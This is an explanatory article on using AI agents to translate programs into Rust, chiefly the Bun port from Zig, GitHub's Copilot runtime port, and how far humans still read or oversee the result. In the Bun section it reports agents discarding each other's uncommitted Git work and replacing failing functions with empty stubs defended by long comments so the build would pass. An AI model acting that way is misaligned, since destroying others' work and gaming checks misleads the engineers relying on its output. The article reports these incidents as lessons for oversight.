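# Using AI to translate code into systems languages, and what happens to human oversight when nobody reads the result

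## Systems languages and automatic translation

Code translation converts a computer program from one programming language into another, ideally without changing what the program does for its users. Programmers have long done it by hand or with tools that apply fixed rules. AI language models now do it too, and quickly. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used the model Claude to translate the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, which is too fast for anyone to read the code as it is produced.

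Source code is the text that programmers write and read. A processor runs machine code instead, which consists of long strings of numbers that stand for elementary operations such as adding two values or copying a byte. A compiler translates source code into machine code before the program runs, and it produces no machine code if the source breaks the rules of the language. Errors caught at this stage, called "compile time", never reach users, but errors that appear only while the program runs, at "run time", may well do so.

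Python, by contrast, usually relies on another program, the interpreter, to run the code and manage memory. Many languages that manage memory automatically use garbage collection, which the Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?* describes as a regular search, while the program runs, for memory it no longer needs. Running programs this way uses extra processor time and takes away the programmer's control over where data is stored and when the program releases memory.

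A systems language, such as C, C++, Zig or Rust, leaves that control with the programmer, so people use these languages for operating systems, browsers and servers. Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, attributes C's speed to how closely its constructs match the machine's operations. Managed languages cannot simply take over this work. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, calls Java and Kotlin complementary to the systems languages in Android, because an operating system needs low-level control and predictable behaviour.

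In C and C++, programmers gain control but lose memory safety, which is the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. Python offers that guarantee, and SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* lists it among the memory-safe languages, along with Java, Go and Rust. Rust is unusual among them because it combines memory safety with the control of a systems language.

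### A password check that lets strangers in

In a February 2026 keynote, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach showed how even a short C program can go wrong. Wallach manages a programme for translating C into Rust at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. His example program copies the user's password into an eight-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) and compares it with the correct password, "s3cr8tpw". A separate variable, the success flag, starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the two match. The program then prints a welcome if the flag is anything other than 0.

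The trouble lies in the copying. C's standard copying function has no information about the size of the buffer and carries on to the end of the input, so whatever does not fit lands on the neighbouring memory. Suppose the compiler has put the flag directly behind the buffer:

| Password typed | What the buffer holds | What the flag holds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess | five letters and a closing zero | 0 | no welcome |
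| s3cr8tpw | all eight characters | the closing zero, then 1 after the match | welcome |
| aaaaaaaaa (nine letters) | eight letters | the ninth letter, stored as 97 | welcome, without the password |

In the middle row, even the correct password overflows the buffer, because C marks the end of every piece of text with a zero byte and the password therefore needs nine bytes. The error has no visible effect, since the extra zero overwrites another zero. Someone who tried the right password and a few short wrong ones would conclude that the program worked. The outcome might differ with another memory layout. As Sartakov explains, such an error is "undefined behaviour", which means the C standard places no requirements on what happens.

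Wallach asked Google's Gemini model to translate the program into safe, simple Rust. The result has no eight-byte buffer and no flag. It compares the typed text with the password directly and prints the welcome if they match. Rust stores the length of a piece of text along with it, so a nine-letter guess is treated like any other wrong guess. A translation that kept the buffer would also have been safe, though in a cruder way, because safe Rust checks the buffer's bounds at run time and the program would have halted instead of writing past the end.

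### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe code

Much of the protection against overflows therefore happens while the program runs. Rust's ownership and borrowing rules, which the compiler enforces before the program runs, guard against different memory errors, in which a program uses memory after freeing it or frees it twice.

The Rust Project defines ownership with three rules. Every value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and when the owner goes out of scope (when the program leaves the part of the code where that variable exists), the program frees the value's memory. If a programmer assigns a variable holding the text "hello" to a second variable, Rust treats the assignment as a move, and only the second variable then owns the text. If both variables owned it, the program would try to free the same memory twice. If a later line still uses the first variable, the compiler reports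 an error and produces no program.

Moving everything would be tiresome, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference, which points to the data without owning it. Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, part of an annotated edition of Rust's handbook, reduces the rules to the principle that no data may be reachable by two routes and open to change at the same time. In its example, a list of three numbers fills its block of memory. The program takes a reference to the third number and then adds a fourth. To make room, the list moves to a larger block and frees the old one, which leaves the reference pointing at freed memory. The Rust compiler rejects this because a borrowed list loses its permission to change until the last use of the reference. If the addition comes after that last use, the same lines compile. The permissions exist only inside the compiler and add no work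 when the program runs.

A compiler that must never let a bad program through will turn away some good ones, and some jobs, such as talking to hardware, lie beyond what it can check. For these Rust has unsafe code, parts of a program marked "unsafe" where the programmer answers for memory safety. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* lists five things that only such code may do:

- follow a raw pointer, a memory address whose validity the compiler does not check;
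- call a function marked unsafe;
- read or change a global variable that is open to change;
- implement an unsafe trait, a set of promised behaviours that the compiler cannot verify;
- read a field of a union, a piece of memory that may hold one of several kinds of data.

All other checks stay on. A typical use of unsafe code is a function that splits a list in two and lets the caller change both halves. This is harmless because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler treats them as two simultaneous borrows of one list and rejects the code. Rust's standard library implements the split with a few unsafe lines inside an ordinary function, which first checks that the splitting point is within the list.

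The unsafe label shows a reader where to look for memory errors, and this seems to have worked at Google. Vander Stoep reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. His team had found one potential memory vulnerability in some 5 million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of around 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. A rate based on one fault is unreliable, and people have had many more years to find faults in the C and C++, but the gap is too large for these to explain easily. Vander Stoep names the extra scrutiny that unsafe blocks receive as one likely cause, and a translation that nobody reads would not get that scrutiny.

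### Reasons for translating

Nearly every case for leaving C starts with security. Google (2021) traced about 70% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors. Wallach gives roughly the same share for critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, and Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, still write of "up to 70%". Much of this evidence comes from companies with huge C and C++ codebases, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of software, such as a payroll system in Java. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), issued with the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive remedy.

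That remedy does not strictly require translation. According to Vander Stoep, Google's strategy for Android had concentrated on new code, and by 2025 memory errors made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities. An organisation could do the same, leaving its old C alone and waiting for memory errors to decline. Wallach answers that Android still has memory vulnerabilities after years of gradual rewriting, and that most owners of old software have no budget even for that.

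How much speed and running cost matter as reasons to translate a program depends on its original language. Translating C to Rust may improve them little, and the attraction is gaining safety without a serious loss in either. Wallach rates Rust's performance and memory use as competitive with C's. A program translated from Python no longer needs an interpreter, and the same machine can often do more work.

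Rewriting code by hand is also expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, and told Hurley (2024) that organisations "simply can't afford to pay enough people". At $1,000 a line, rewriting iodine, a networking program of about 12,500 lines of C, would cost $12.5 million. Sartakov translated it with AI in 37 developer-hours over four working days. The comparison is rough, because the estimate is a round number for old software in bulk and iodine is a single program of moderate size, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the estimate is well off for iodine.

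### Three kinds of translator

The oldest automatic approach uses fixed rules, and its best-known tool is c2rust. It parses the C source into a syntax tree, converts this into the corresponding Rust tree and prints the result as Rust. The output keeps the structure of the original nearly line by line. Immunant's *C2Rust*, the tool's own documentation, says that the main goal is to preserve function and that safe, idiomatic Rust (Rust as a skilled programmer would write it) ultimately takes manual effort. The rules cannot supply information that is missing from the C source. For example, where C code steps through memory by arithmetic on addresses, the source does not record where the bounds are, so c2rust reproduces the arithmetic without bounds checks and marks the functions unsafe. Sartakov calls the result C code in Rust syntax. In an example from Wallach's keynote, c2rust turns a three-line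 C program that greets the user by name into more than thirty lines of Rust, and the program still crashes when the user gives no name.

Language models have roughly the opposite strengths. They write idiomatic Rust, as Gemini did with the password check, but *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can make mistakes and can handle only a limited amount of code at once. In DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), Wallach judged chatbot translations "often very good, but not always". The models have improved a great deal since, and by 2026 he was stressing a different difficulty, that it is harder to get evidence that a translation is equivalent to the original than to get the translation.

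Such evidence usually comes from a test suite, a set of automatic checks that compare what a program does with what it should do. Engineers can run the old program's suite on the new program. A failure indicates a fault somewhere, but a pass shows only that the program works in the cases someone thought to include. Wallach (2026) notes in the abstract of *Solving the Memory Safety Problem, Once and for All* that many older programs have no comprehensive suite.

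Tests also made it possible to use agents, which are language models that work through a task by themselves. An agent writes some code, runs the compiler and the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) describe this approach as freedom plus guardrails and contrast it with the common strategy of sending a model a series of queries.

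Combined translators use both rules and models, as in Sartakov's work on iodine. He first ran c2rust, which produced a complete, working Rust program that was almost entirely unsafe. An agent then rewrote it one function at a time, starting with functions that depend on no others. Each new version had to compile, follow a list of style rules, and then carry real network traffic for at least 30 seconds. When a version failed the traffic test, the system ran the old and new code on identical inputs and reported to the model where they diverged. The traffic test proved necessary at one stage, when the program compiled cleanly and opened its connection but transferred no data because parts of it were waiting for each other forever. In the finished program, 198 of the original 463 raw-pointer calculations and similar unsafe operations remained, nearly all of them where Rust meets C code or the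 operating system.

Before agents, people finished the migration after a tool had done the initial translation. Galois' *C2Rust* still describes the state of the art as running the tool and then having an expert team complete the migration. A team that rewrites a program by hand has to understand each function, so its members end up knowing the code. In Sartakov's procedure, the human decided what to translate next, set the architecture and handled exceptions, while the agent revised its own work without human action at each step. The compiler checks memory use outside the unsafe blocks, and the tests check the cases they contain, but this leaves open what people still know about the program if nobody reads it.

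## How AI agents translate a large program

Sartakov's agent rewrote iodine one function at a time. Bun was about forty times as large, and to translate it Sumner had dozens of agents write, check and repair code in parallel. The fullest account is Sumner's own *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), which describes each stage of the work, including the ones that went wrong. He is not a neutral source, because he created Bun, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, bought it in December 2025 and now employs him. But outsiders can check some of his figures against Bun's public log of commits (saved changes to the code). *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of that log, counts 6,755 commits, close to Sumner's 6,778.

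### Decisions before the translation

Bun runs and tests JavaScript programs and installs the packages they depend on. It was written in Zig, which is not garbage-collected as JavaScript is, so Bun's developers had to keep track of both kinds of memory wherever the two languages met. They often failed to do so, and Sumner's sample of bugs fixed in the last Zig version consists largely of cases where the program used memory after freeing it, freed it twice or never freed it. The team already ran a memory-error detector on every commit and fed Bun random inputs around the clock. Stricter style rules were another option, but reviewers would have had to enforce them, whereas the compiler catches many of these bugs in safe Rust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, says the main problem was instead the quality of Bun's code.

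Programmers have long distrusted complete rewrites. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, cites Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Sumner shared this distrust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and he estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand. Bug fixes and new features would have had to wait.

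Before starting, he decided to replace Bun all at once rather than piece by piece. Years earlier he had ported part of another program from Go to Zig by hand, and he had concluded that a gradual rewrite fills the code with temporary connections between old and new. He also decided that the Rust should be a literal translation, as close to the original's structure as c2rust's output is, so that his team would still recognise the program. They could make it more idiomatic later.

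He was also unusually lucky that the same tests could run unchanged on the Zig and Rust versions, because Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and tests Bun from the outside.

### From the porting guide to a first draft

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how the patterns in Bun's Zig code should map to Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide for the other agents to follow. A how-to guide based partly on this port (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a document as mainly lookup tables that pair types and idioms in one language with their equivalents in the other. Eight agents then searched the porting guide for eight common kinds of failure that Sumner had chosen by intuition.

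The Rust compiler must establish what owns each piece of memory and how long each reference to it stays valid (the reference's lifetime). The Zig source leaves this information out, and a lookup table cannot supply it. Anthropic gives the example of a Zig function that reserves 1,024 bytes, fills them and returns them. The caller must free the memory, but only a comment mentions this. If the caller doesn't, the program still works but leaks memory. In the Rust version, ownership passes to the caller and Rust frees the memory automatically.

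To make this knowledge explicit, Sumner had agents go through every field of every data structure in Bun and trace how the program used it. Where a field's lifetime was hard to express in Rust, one agent proposed a lifetime and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The answers went into a table of memory lifetimes that the translating agents could consult. More agents then checked the table and the porting guide against each other for contradictions, and Sumner read both himself. Mistakes at this stage could spread, since every agent that relied on a wrong entry would repeat it.

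He next tried the procedure on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two compared it with the Zig and the guides, and a fourth made the corrections. Anthropic instead says that one agent translated the three files by following the guide, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. The two accounts may describe successive parts of the same trial. Anthropic also says the trial exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole translation.

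The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the code, and some of them began setting aside or throwing away uncommitted work, including each other's, with commands to Git, the program that records versions of the code. Sumner had Claude ban these commands in the agents' instructions, along with the compiler and anything else slow. He then spread the agents over four copies of the code, sixteen to a copy, because a separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk.

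With about 64 agents working at once, the translation peaked at roughly 1,300 lines a minute. According to Sumner's hourly log, the agents committed some 757,000 lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, though none of the code worked yet. Before being committed, each line went through two reviewing agents, which saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

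### Errors as a work list

The agents now had a complete draft but had never compiled it. Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about a hundred crates, Rust's units of compilation, because smaller units compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, and much of Bun's code had them. One group of agents worked out where the offending code should go, and another moved it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors.

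These errors became the work list. A script ran the compiler on each crate, saved the errors to a file and grouped them. The 64 agents then divided the list, again with one agent fixing, two reviewing and one applying the corrections. The compiler ran only at the start of each round so that the agents would not interfere with each other. Sumner did not need to plan thousands of individual repairs, because any remaining errors would appear in the next round.

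But a list of errors can also get shorter without the code being properly translated. Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and agents began replacing functions that failed with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that compile but don't do the work. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to defend their workarounds. The compiler could not have alerted Sumner to the problem, but he found it by looking at what the agents produced. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

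The program compiled but crashed at startup on the first attempt to print Bun's version number. Agents worked through Bun's commands one by one, using the record of each crash to find the next thing to fix, until Bun could run its own tests. They then worked through the failing tests, taking about 100 random test files at a time. For each failure, one agent proposed a fix and two reviewed it. Some tests deliberately use up all the machine's network connections or start around 10,000 processes, so Sumner had to isolate them from the rest of the work. The machine still crashed several times.

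The project's build servers then ran the full test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows came last. On Debian Linux alone, the suite ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, or individual checks of a result, compared with just over a million assertions on Windows. Sumner confirmed that the tests weren't being skipped and tried several commands on his own machine. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, he merged 1,009,272 new lines into Bun's main code.

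At Anthropic's list prices, the model use up to that point would have cost around $165,000, or about 31 cents for each line of Zig. This leaves out Sumner's own time, the years of earlier work on the test suite, and all later work, including 11 rounds of AI security review by July. The comparison with three engineers working for a year is Sumner's estimate, and nobody will ever test it. Even if he overestimated the time by a factor of ten, the agents would still have been about three times as fast.

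### Correcting the process, and what Sumner read

Anthropic summarizes the method as fixing the process that produced the code ("you don't fix the code"). If reviewing agents keep finding the same mistake in different files, the engineer adds a sentence to the porting guide and has the affected files translated again. If many tests fail for the same reason, the engineer changes the rule that caused the failures. Sumner's ban on Git commands and his rule about long comments were corrections of this kind.

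Agents repaired thousands of individual pieces of code, but the rule is about where the person should look. Anthropic advises engineers to leave single failures to the agents and look for patterns. This makes sense at this scale, because an engineer who repairs one file by hand leaves the same mistake in all the others, and may lose the repair when agents translate the file again. But a mistake that occurs once, in code that compiles and that no test exercises, produces no pattern for the engineer to notice. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before and failed afterwards), all since fixed.

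For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output for problems. When he reviewed the final change, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing both guides. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, with the two versions side by side, though he does not say how much. To read every merged line in that time, he would have had to cover 64 lines a minute, day and night, so he must have left most of it unread or only glanced at it.

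Bun's Rust code has therefore been only partly read, and its reader, Sumner, had an advantage few others would have. He wrote the first version of Bun himself, over a year and without AI, so when he compared a Rust function with its Zig original, he already understood the original. He claims that anyone who understands the Zig will understand the Rust. That is plausible for a literal translation, but it doesn't help a newcomer who has never seen the Zig.

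### Bun since the merge

Anthropic started using the translation before Bun's own users had a stable release of it. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has run on it since a version released on 17 June. In July the programmer Willison (2026) searched his installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files. According to Sumner, startup was 10% faster on Linux and hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

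The public release took longer. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists several announced dates, beginning with 7 July, that passed without a release. Bun 1.4, the first version in Rust, came out on 20 August. The announcement from Sumner's team, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. That total covers all the team's work since 1.3, so it can't be credited to Rust.

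Users have run into problems since then, but it is hard to tell how many the translation caused. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log of the upgrade, records four things that broke, including a function that had disappeared and a settings file that the new version rejected because it reads the format more strictly. Small edits fixed all four, and they look more like changes in Bun's rules than translation errors. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) mentions security advisories in October. The fixes it names are an updated decoder for compressed data and the removal of a compromised security certificate, and neither suggests that the port was the cause. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 further fixes on 10 October, again without separating translation errors from older bugs.

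The same release also adds a built-in TypeScript type checker to Bun, which the team ported from Microsoft's Go version. The checker finds mismatches such as text where the program expects a number. It passes all 51,210 official conformance tests, but the team didn't think this was enough for such a complex program. It also deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects and compared the new checker's error messages with those of the original. In May, the team had considered a passing test suite and some manual checks enough to merge the port of Bun itself.

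Agents have taken over much of the routine work on Bun. Piirainen counted about 15,800 commits from the project's own bot and 790 from Sumner in the month before the August release. Commits vary in size, so these counts do not show how much of the code each wrote. Still, Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude". If people read only a small part of those changes, the share of Bun that anyone knows will shrink further, even though the port is finished.

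### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub took a slower approach with a program of similar size, the Copilot runtime, which is the software behind its AI coding assistant. The runtime manages user sessions, sends requests to the models and runs their tool calls. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents the port as a rewrite that would have been impractical before agents. Stephen Toub, a GitHub engineer, led the work, and Copilot's own agents wrote most of the code.

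GitHub's original program was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so GitHub had less to gain in safety than Bun did, but it did gain speed. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports benchmarks by GitHub in which the Rust version is three to six times as fast when it runs as a separate process, and six to 21 times as fast when it runs inside the program that uses it, which users have to switch on.

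Toub's team replaced the old program in pieces over about 14.5 weeks, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust and spending roughly $120,000 on model use. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), an interface for calling compiled code from JavaScript let the remaining TypeScript and the new Rust work together. The Rust arrived in 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can examine before accepting them, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Sumner had rejected this approach because it requires temporary code, but it gave GitHub a working product at every stage, and the team could find faults in a new piece before the next one arrived.

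Working in pieces also gave people more chances to read the code. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, and automated tests ran alongside their reviews. But the 128 pull requests contained 800,000 lines, an average of more than 6,000 each. That is a lot to read closely, and Jovanović writes that no human read all of the Rust.

GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's more careful claim that a single developer did most of a job that would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The rest of the team meanwhile kept adding features, which Sumner had thought impossible during a rewrite by hand.

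### Where people still decided

Anthropic's guide also describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at the company, ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript over a weekend, mainly because building a new release took half an hour. TypeScript isn't a systems language, but the case is useful because Krieger had neither of Sumner's advantages. He was redesigning the program, so nobody could compare old and new line by line, and he had no test suite that would run on both. He gave the agents a design document to follow, after asking agents to look for flaws in it. He had them port the whole program three times, improving the instructions between attempts, and kept only the third version. Claude wrote a script to check the port by running seven realistic tasks on both programs and comparing the results. It later designed a larger set of tests and ran it on four successive nights,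 fixing what failed.

A developer whom Willison (2026) quoted in February kept much tighter control when he translated part of a JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript, from C++ to Rust. He chose what to port and in what order, decided what the Rust should look like and steered the agents through hundreds of small prompts. The new code had to produce the same output as the old code, byte for byte, and he reported no regressions.

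| Port | New code | Time | Lines per day, roughly | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, Zig to Rust | 1,009,272 lines | 11 days | 92,000 | One engineer wrote the guides with Claude, corrected the process and read part of the code |
| Copilot runtime, TypeScript to Rust | over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | 8,000 | One engineer led, and colleagues reviewed 128 separate changes |
| Krieger's tool, Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines | a weekend | 80,000 | One engineer set the design and discarded two complete attempts |
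| Part of a JavaScript engine, C++ to Rust | about 25,000 lines | two weeks | 1,800 | One developer directed the agents in small steps |

In the two fastest ports, the engineer worked mainly through written instructions and automatic checks. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the programs differ in difficulty. But the speeds would be hard to explain if someone had followed the code closely as the agents wrote it, because a developer can look at most of the code at 1,800 lines a day but not at 80,000 or more.

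People, not agents, chose the goal in all four cases. They decided whether to keep the old structure or redesign it, whether to replace the program at once or in stages, and what would count as success. Anthropic treats defining success as a precondition for starting, and recommends running the tests on the original program, where they should pass, and then on a deliberately broken one, where they should fail. It says people should spend most of their hours at the beginning, on the guide and the trial. This reverses the usual order in a team where colleagues read the code after someone has written it.

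### "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code"

In late 2025, before any of these ports, a job advertisement for a Microsoft team set out a similar ambition, giving its guiding aim as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Arie van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* describes the larger plan as replacing a billion lines of C and C++ with Rust by 2030. At the advertised rate, that would take a thousand engineer-months, or about twenty engineers working for a little over four years. After the advertisement drew wide attention, its author, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt, clarified that his team was researching translation tools and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

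Van Deursen, a professor of software engineering at Delft, admired the ambition but called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines within months. He wrote that board members in government and finance, whose main problem is old software, would love to believe this and might wait for such an engineer to appear.

Van Deursen turned out to be wrong about speed. A few months after the advertisement, Sumner used agents to produce a million lines in 11 days. Bun is smaller than the programs van Deursen had in mind, but nothing in Sumner's account suggests that it was close to the largest program the agents could handle.

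The objection is stronger for the organisations he was worried about. Sumner was translating a program he had designed, and he had more than a million assertions to detect the agents' errors. Many older programs lack such tests, and the people who wrote them may have retired long ago. Krieger's port shows that agents can build the missing tests by treating the old program as the standard. But such tests preserve whatever the old program does, including its mistakes, so someone at the bank or the ministry still has to know which behaviours are mistakes.

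## What a translation can preserve: behaviour, safety and readability

A translation is behaviourally equivalent to the old program if both give the same observable result for every permitted input. Someone has to decide which inputs are permitted and which results count as observable, and for most programs nobody has written that down.

Printed output and error codes almost always count as part of a program's behaviour. An error code is the number a program returns when it ends, usually 0 for success, and scripts act on it without anyone reading it. The uutils project has rewritten the basic Unix commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, in Rust. According to its *coreutils 0.9.0*, the developers treat every difference from the GNU versions, which are in C, as a bug, and they aim to match output and error codes exactly.

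Speed and memory use usually don't count as behaviour to preserve, since people often translate a program to improve them. When Sumner had Bun bundle the same project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version, after work on its leaks, used 609 MB. But memory use can also affect what a program does. One of Bun's tests uses a settings file with 25,000 tables nested inside each other and passes only if Bun reports an error, because reading the file used to exhaust the stack, the memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls. The Rust version needed less stack, so it read the whole file and failed the test. Timing also matters in cryptographic software, because an attacker may be able to work out a secret key from how long each operation takes.

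Even after people have settled these questions, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program ever finishes. Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker and wanted to know whether a program P finishes on a given input. They could write a program A that silently runs P on that input and then prints "done", and a program B that only prints "done". A and B are equivalent exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. People can still prove equivalence for particular programs or search for differences with tests.

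### Inputs with no right answer

For some inputs, a C program has no correct behaviour to preserve. A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that is undefined behaviour. Many compiled programs wrap around to −2,147,483,648. But a C compiler may assume that the overflow never happens and therefore delete a programmer's check for whether x + 1 is smaller than x. The same source can behave differently with another compiler or another setting of the same compiler, and then old(x) has no single value for new(x) to match.

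Rust defines what happens when a signed integer overflows. By default, the program halts in a debug build, which developers use while working on the code, and the number wraps around in a release build, which users get. A translator has to decide which behaviour to use, including whether to replace these defaults. *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) found that language models translating from C sometimes write the wrap-around into the Rust explicitly. This probably keeps the result that users of the C program saw, though the C standard never guaranteed it.

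One could instead declare such inputs not permitted, in which case any behaviour on them would count as equivalent. In the password check from Wallach's keynote, a translation that let the stranger in with the nine-letter guess would then be considered as faithful as one that didn't. This is logically consistent but of little use to the owner, who wants the program in Rust largely because of inputs like this one.

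### "Hello" in three versions

The greeting program from Wallach's keynote is a small example of this choice. It prints "Hello," followed by the first word the user typed after the program's name. If the user typed nothing there, the program tries to print the text at a null pointer, an address that holds no text. This is undefined behaviour. Wallach says the program will crash, and on some systems it does, but the C library on most Linux systems prints "(null)" instead of the missing word.

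The c2rust version rebuilds C's list of arguments inside Rust. It converts each argument into C's text format, adds a null pointer at the end, and passes the list to an unsafe function, which moves one place along it and calls C's printing function. If the user gives no name, the printing function receives the same null pointer as in the original C program. Wallach therefore calls this version "bug-for-bug compatible".

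Wallach's idiomatic version is a few lines long. It reads the first argument as a Rust value that holds either text or nothing, and the compiler won't let the program use the text until the programmer has handled the case where there is none. Wallach handles it by substituting an empty string.

| What the user types | C original | c2rust translation | Idiomatic Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Hello, Ada | Hello, Ada | Hello, Ada |
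| nothing | undefined: a crash on some systems, "Hello, (null)" on others | the same as the original on the same system | "Hello, " and no name |
| José, in an older text encoding | the greeting with the same bytes | halts with an error | halts with an error |

The last row isn't in Wallach's keynote, but it follows from the code he shows. Both Rust versions fetch the arguments with a standard function that halts the program if they aren't valid Unicode, whereas C passes on whatever bytes it receives. So the c2rust version is not quite bug-for-bug compatible with the C, and the idiomatic version removes one crash but adds another. Testing all three versions with the name Ada would show no difference between them.

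There is a serious case for a translation reproducing the crash when the name is missing. In corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, a Rust consultant argues that bug-for-bug compatibility is a safety feature, because people's scripts depend on what the old tool did. A script that omitted the name would stop when the C program crashed. With the idiomatic version, it gets a blank greeting and an exit code of 0, and carries on. That is harmless for a greeting, but it might not be if the missing word were the name of a folder to delete.

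On the other hand, C never guaranteed the crash, and preserving it means keeping the unsafe code that causes it. A better translation than either of Wallach's would print an error message and return a failure code. Scripts would then still stop, and the program would behave the same way on every machine. But this requires deciding what the program should do, which its source doesn't settle. c2rust cannot make that decision, and a language model will make it, possibly without reporting it. Gemini's translation of the password check, for example, ends the program quietly if the user gives no password. Wallach asks what "equivalent" means when the code is the only specification, and in the case of the missing name, somebody has to decide.

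### Bun's 19 regressions

Sumner traces most of the port's 19 known regressions to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does something different.

One of them broke hot reloading, which updates a web page in the browser while a developer edits its code. Bun keeps a graph of the files involved. The Zig code added a file to this graph inside an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition is false. Simplified, the line was:

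`assert(add(file) == expected_position)`

The line adds the file and checks that it landed in the right place. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, and the program works out a function's argument before calling it, so it adds the file in every build. The Rust translation used `debug_assert!`, which looks similar but is a macro, a template that the compiler expands into code. The compiler keeps the expression in debug builds but deletes it in release builds, including the call that adds the file. Hot reloading therefore worked in debug builds but failed in release builds for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

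A reader comparing the Zig and the Rust could easily miss this, because the two lines match almost word for word. Someone writing the Rust from scratch might well have added the file on one line and checked its position on the next, which would have avoided the fault.

Another regression affected text in UTF-16, an encoding that stores most characters in two bytes. Suppose a file contains the two-byte mark that identifies the encoding, then "Hi" in four bytes, then one stray byte. Bun reads the bytes after the mark in pairs. The Zig helper divided their number by two and dropped the remainder, so five bytes gave two characters and Bun returned "Hi". The Rust function that replaced it halts the program if the number is odd. A server that read uploaded files this way would have stopped whenever someone uploaded a file with this slight damage.

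The team fixed it by rounding the length down to an even number before the conversion, which restores the old result. The Rust function reasonably rejected the input, since UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes is malformed. But Bun had previously tolerated such files, and its users had no reason to know that this depended on how one helper function did division.

Sumner explains two more bugs. In the first, an agent had set the size of some storage blocks to 64 places instead of 2,048 and added a comment that the number was a stand-in until a later phase of the port. Nobody replaced it. Bun could then store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects hit the limit. Anyone who had read that file carefully would probably have asked about the comment. The smaller blocks also exposed an old mistake, copied by the agents from the Zig code, that made the program go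 one place past the end of a list. Sumner's team had compiled the Zig for macOS and Linux without bounds checks, so the old program could have overwritten other memory at that point, whereas the Rust program halted. The second bug was cosmetic. Part of a formatting marker went missing, and Bun printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

Nineteen regressions in about a million lines is roughly one for every 53,000 lines, which is a low rate for any large change. But the figure includes only regressions noticed by July 2026, and a fault in a rarely used function can go unnoticed for years. The team also wanted some behaviour to change, so strict equivalence wasn't the aim. By the same date, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in the last Zig version.

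### Literal or idiomatic code

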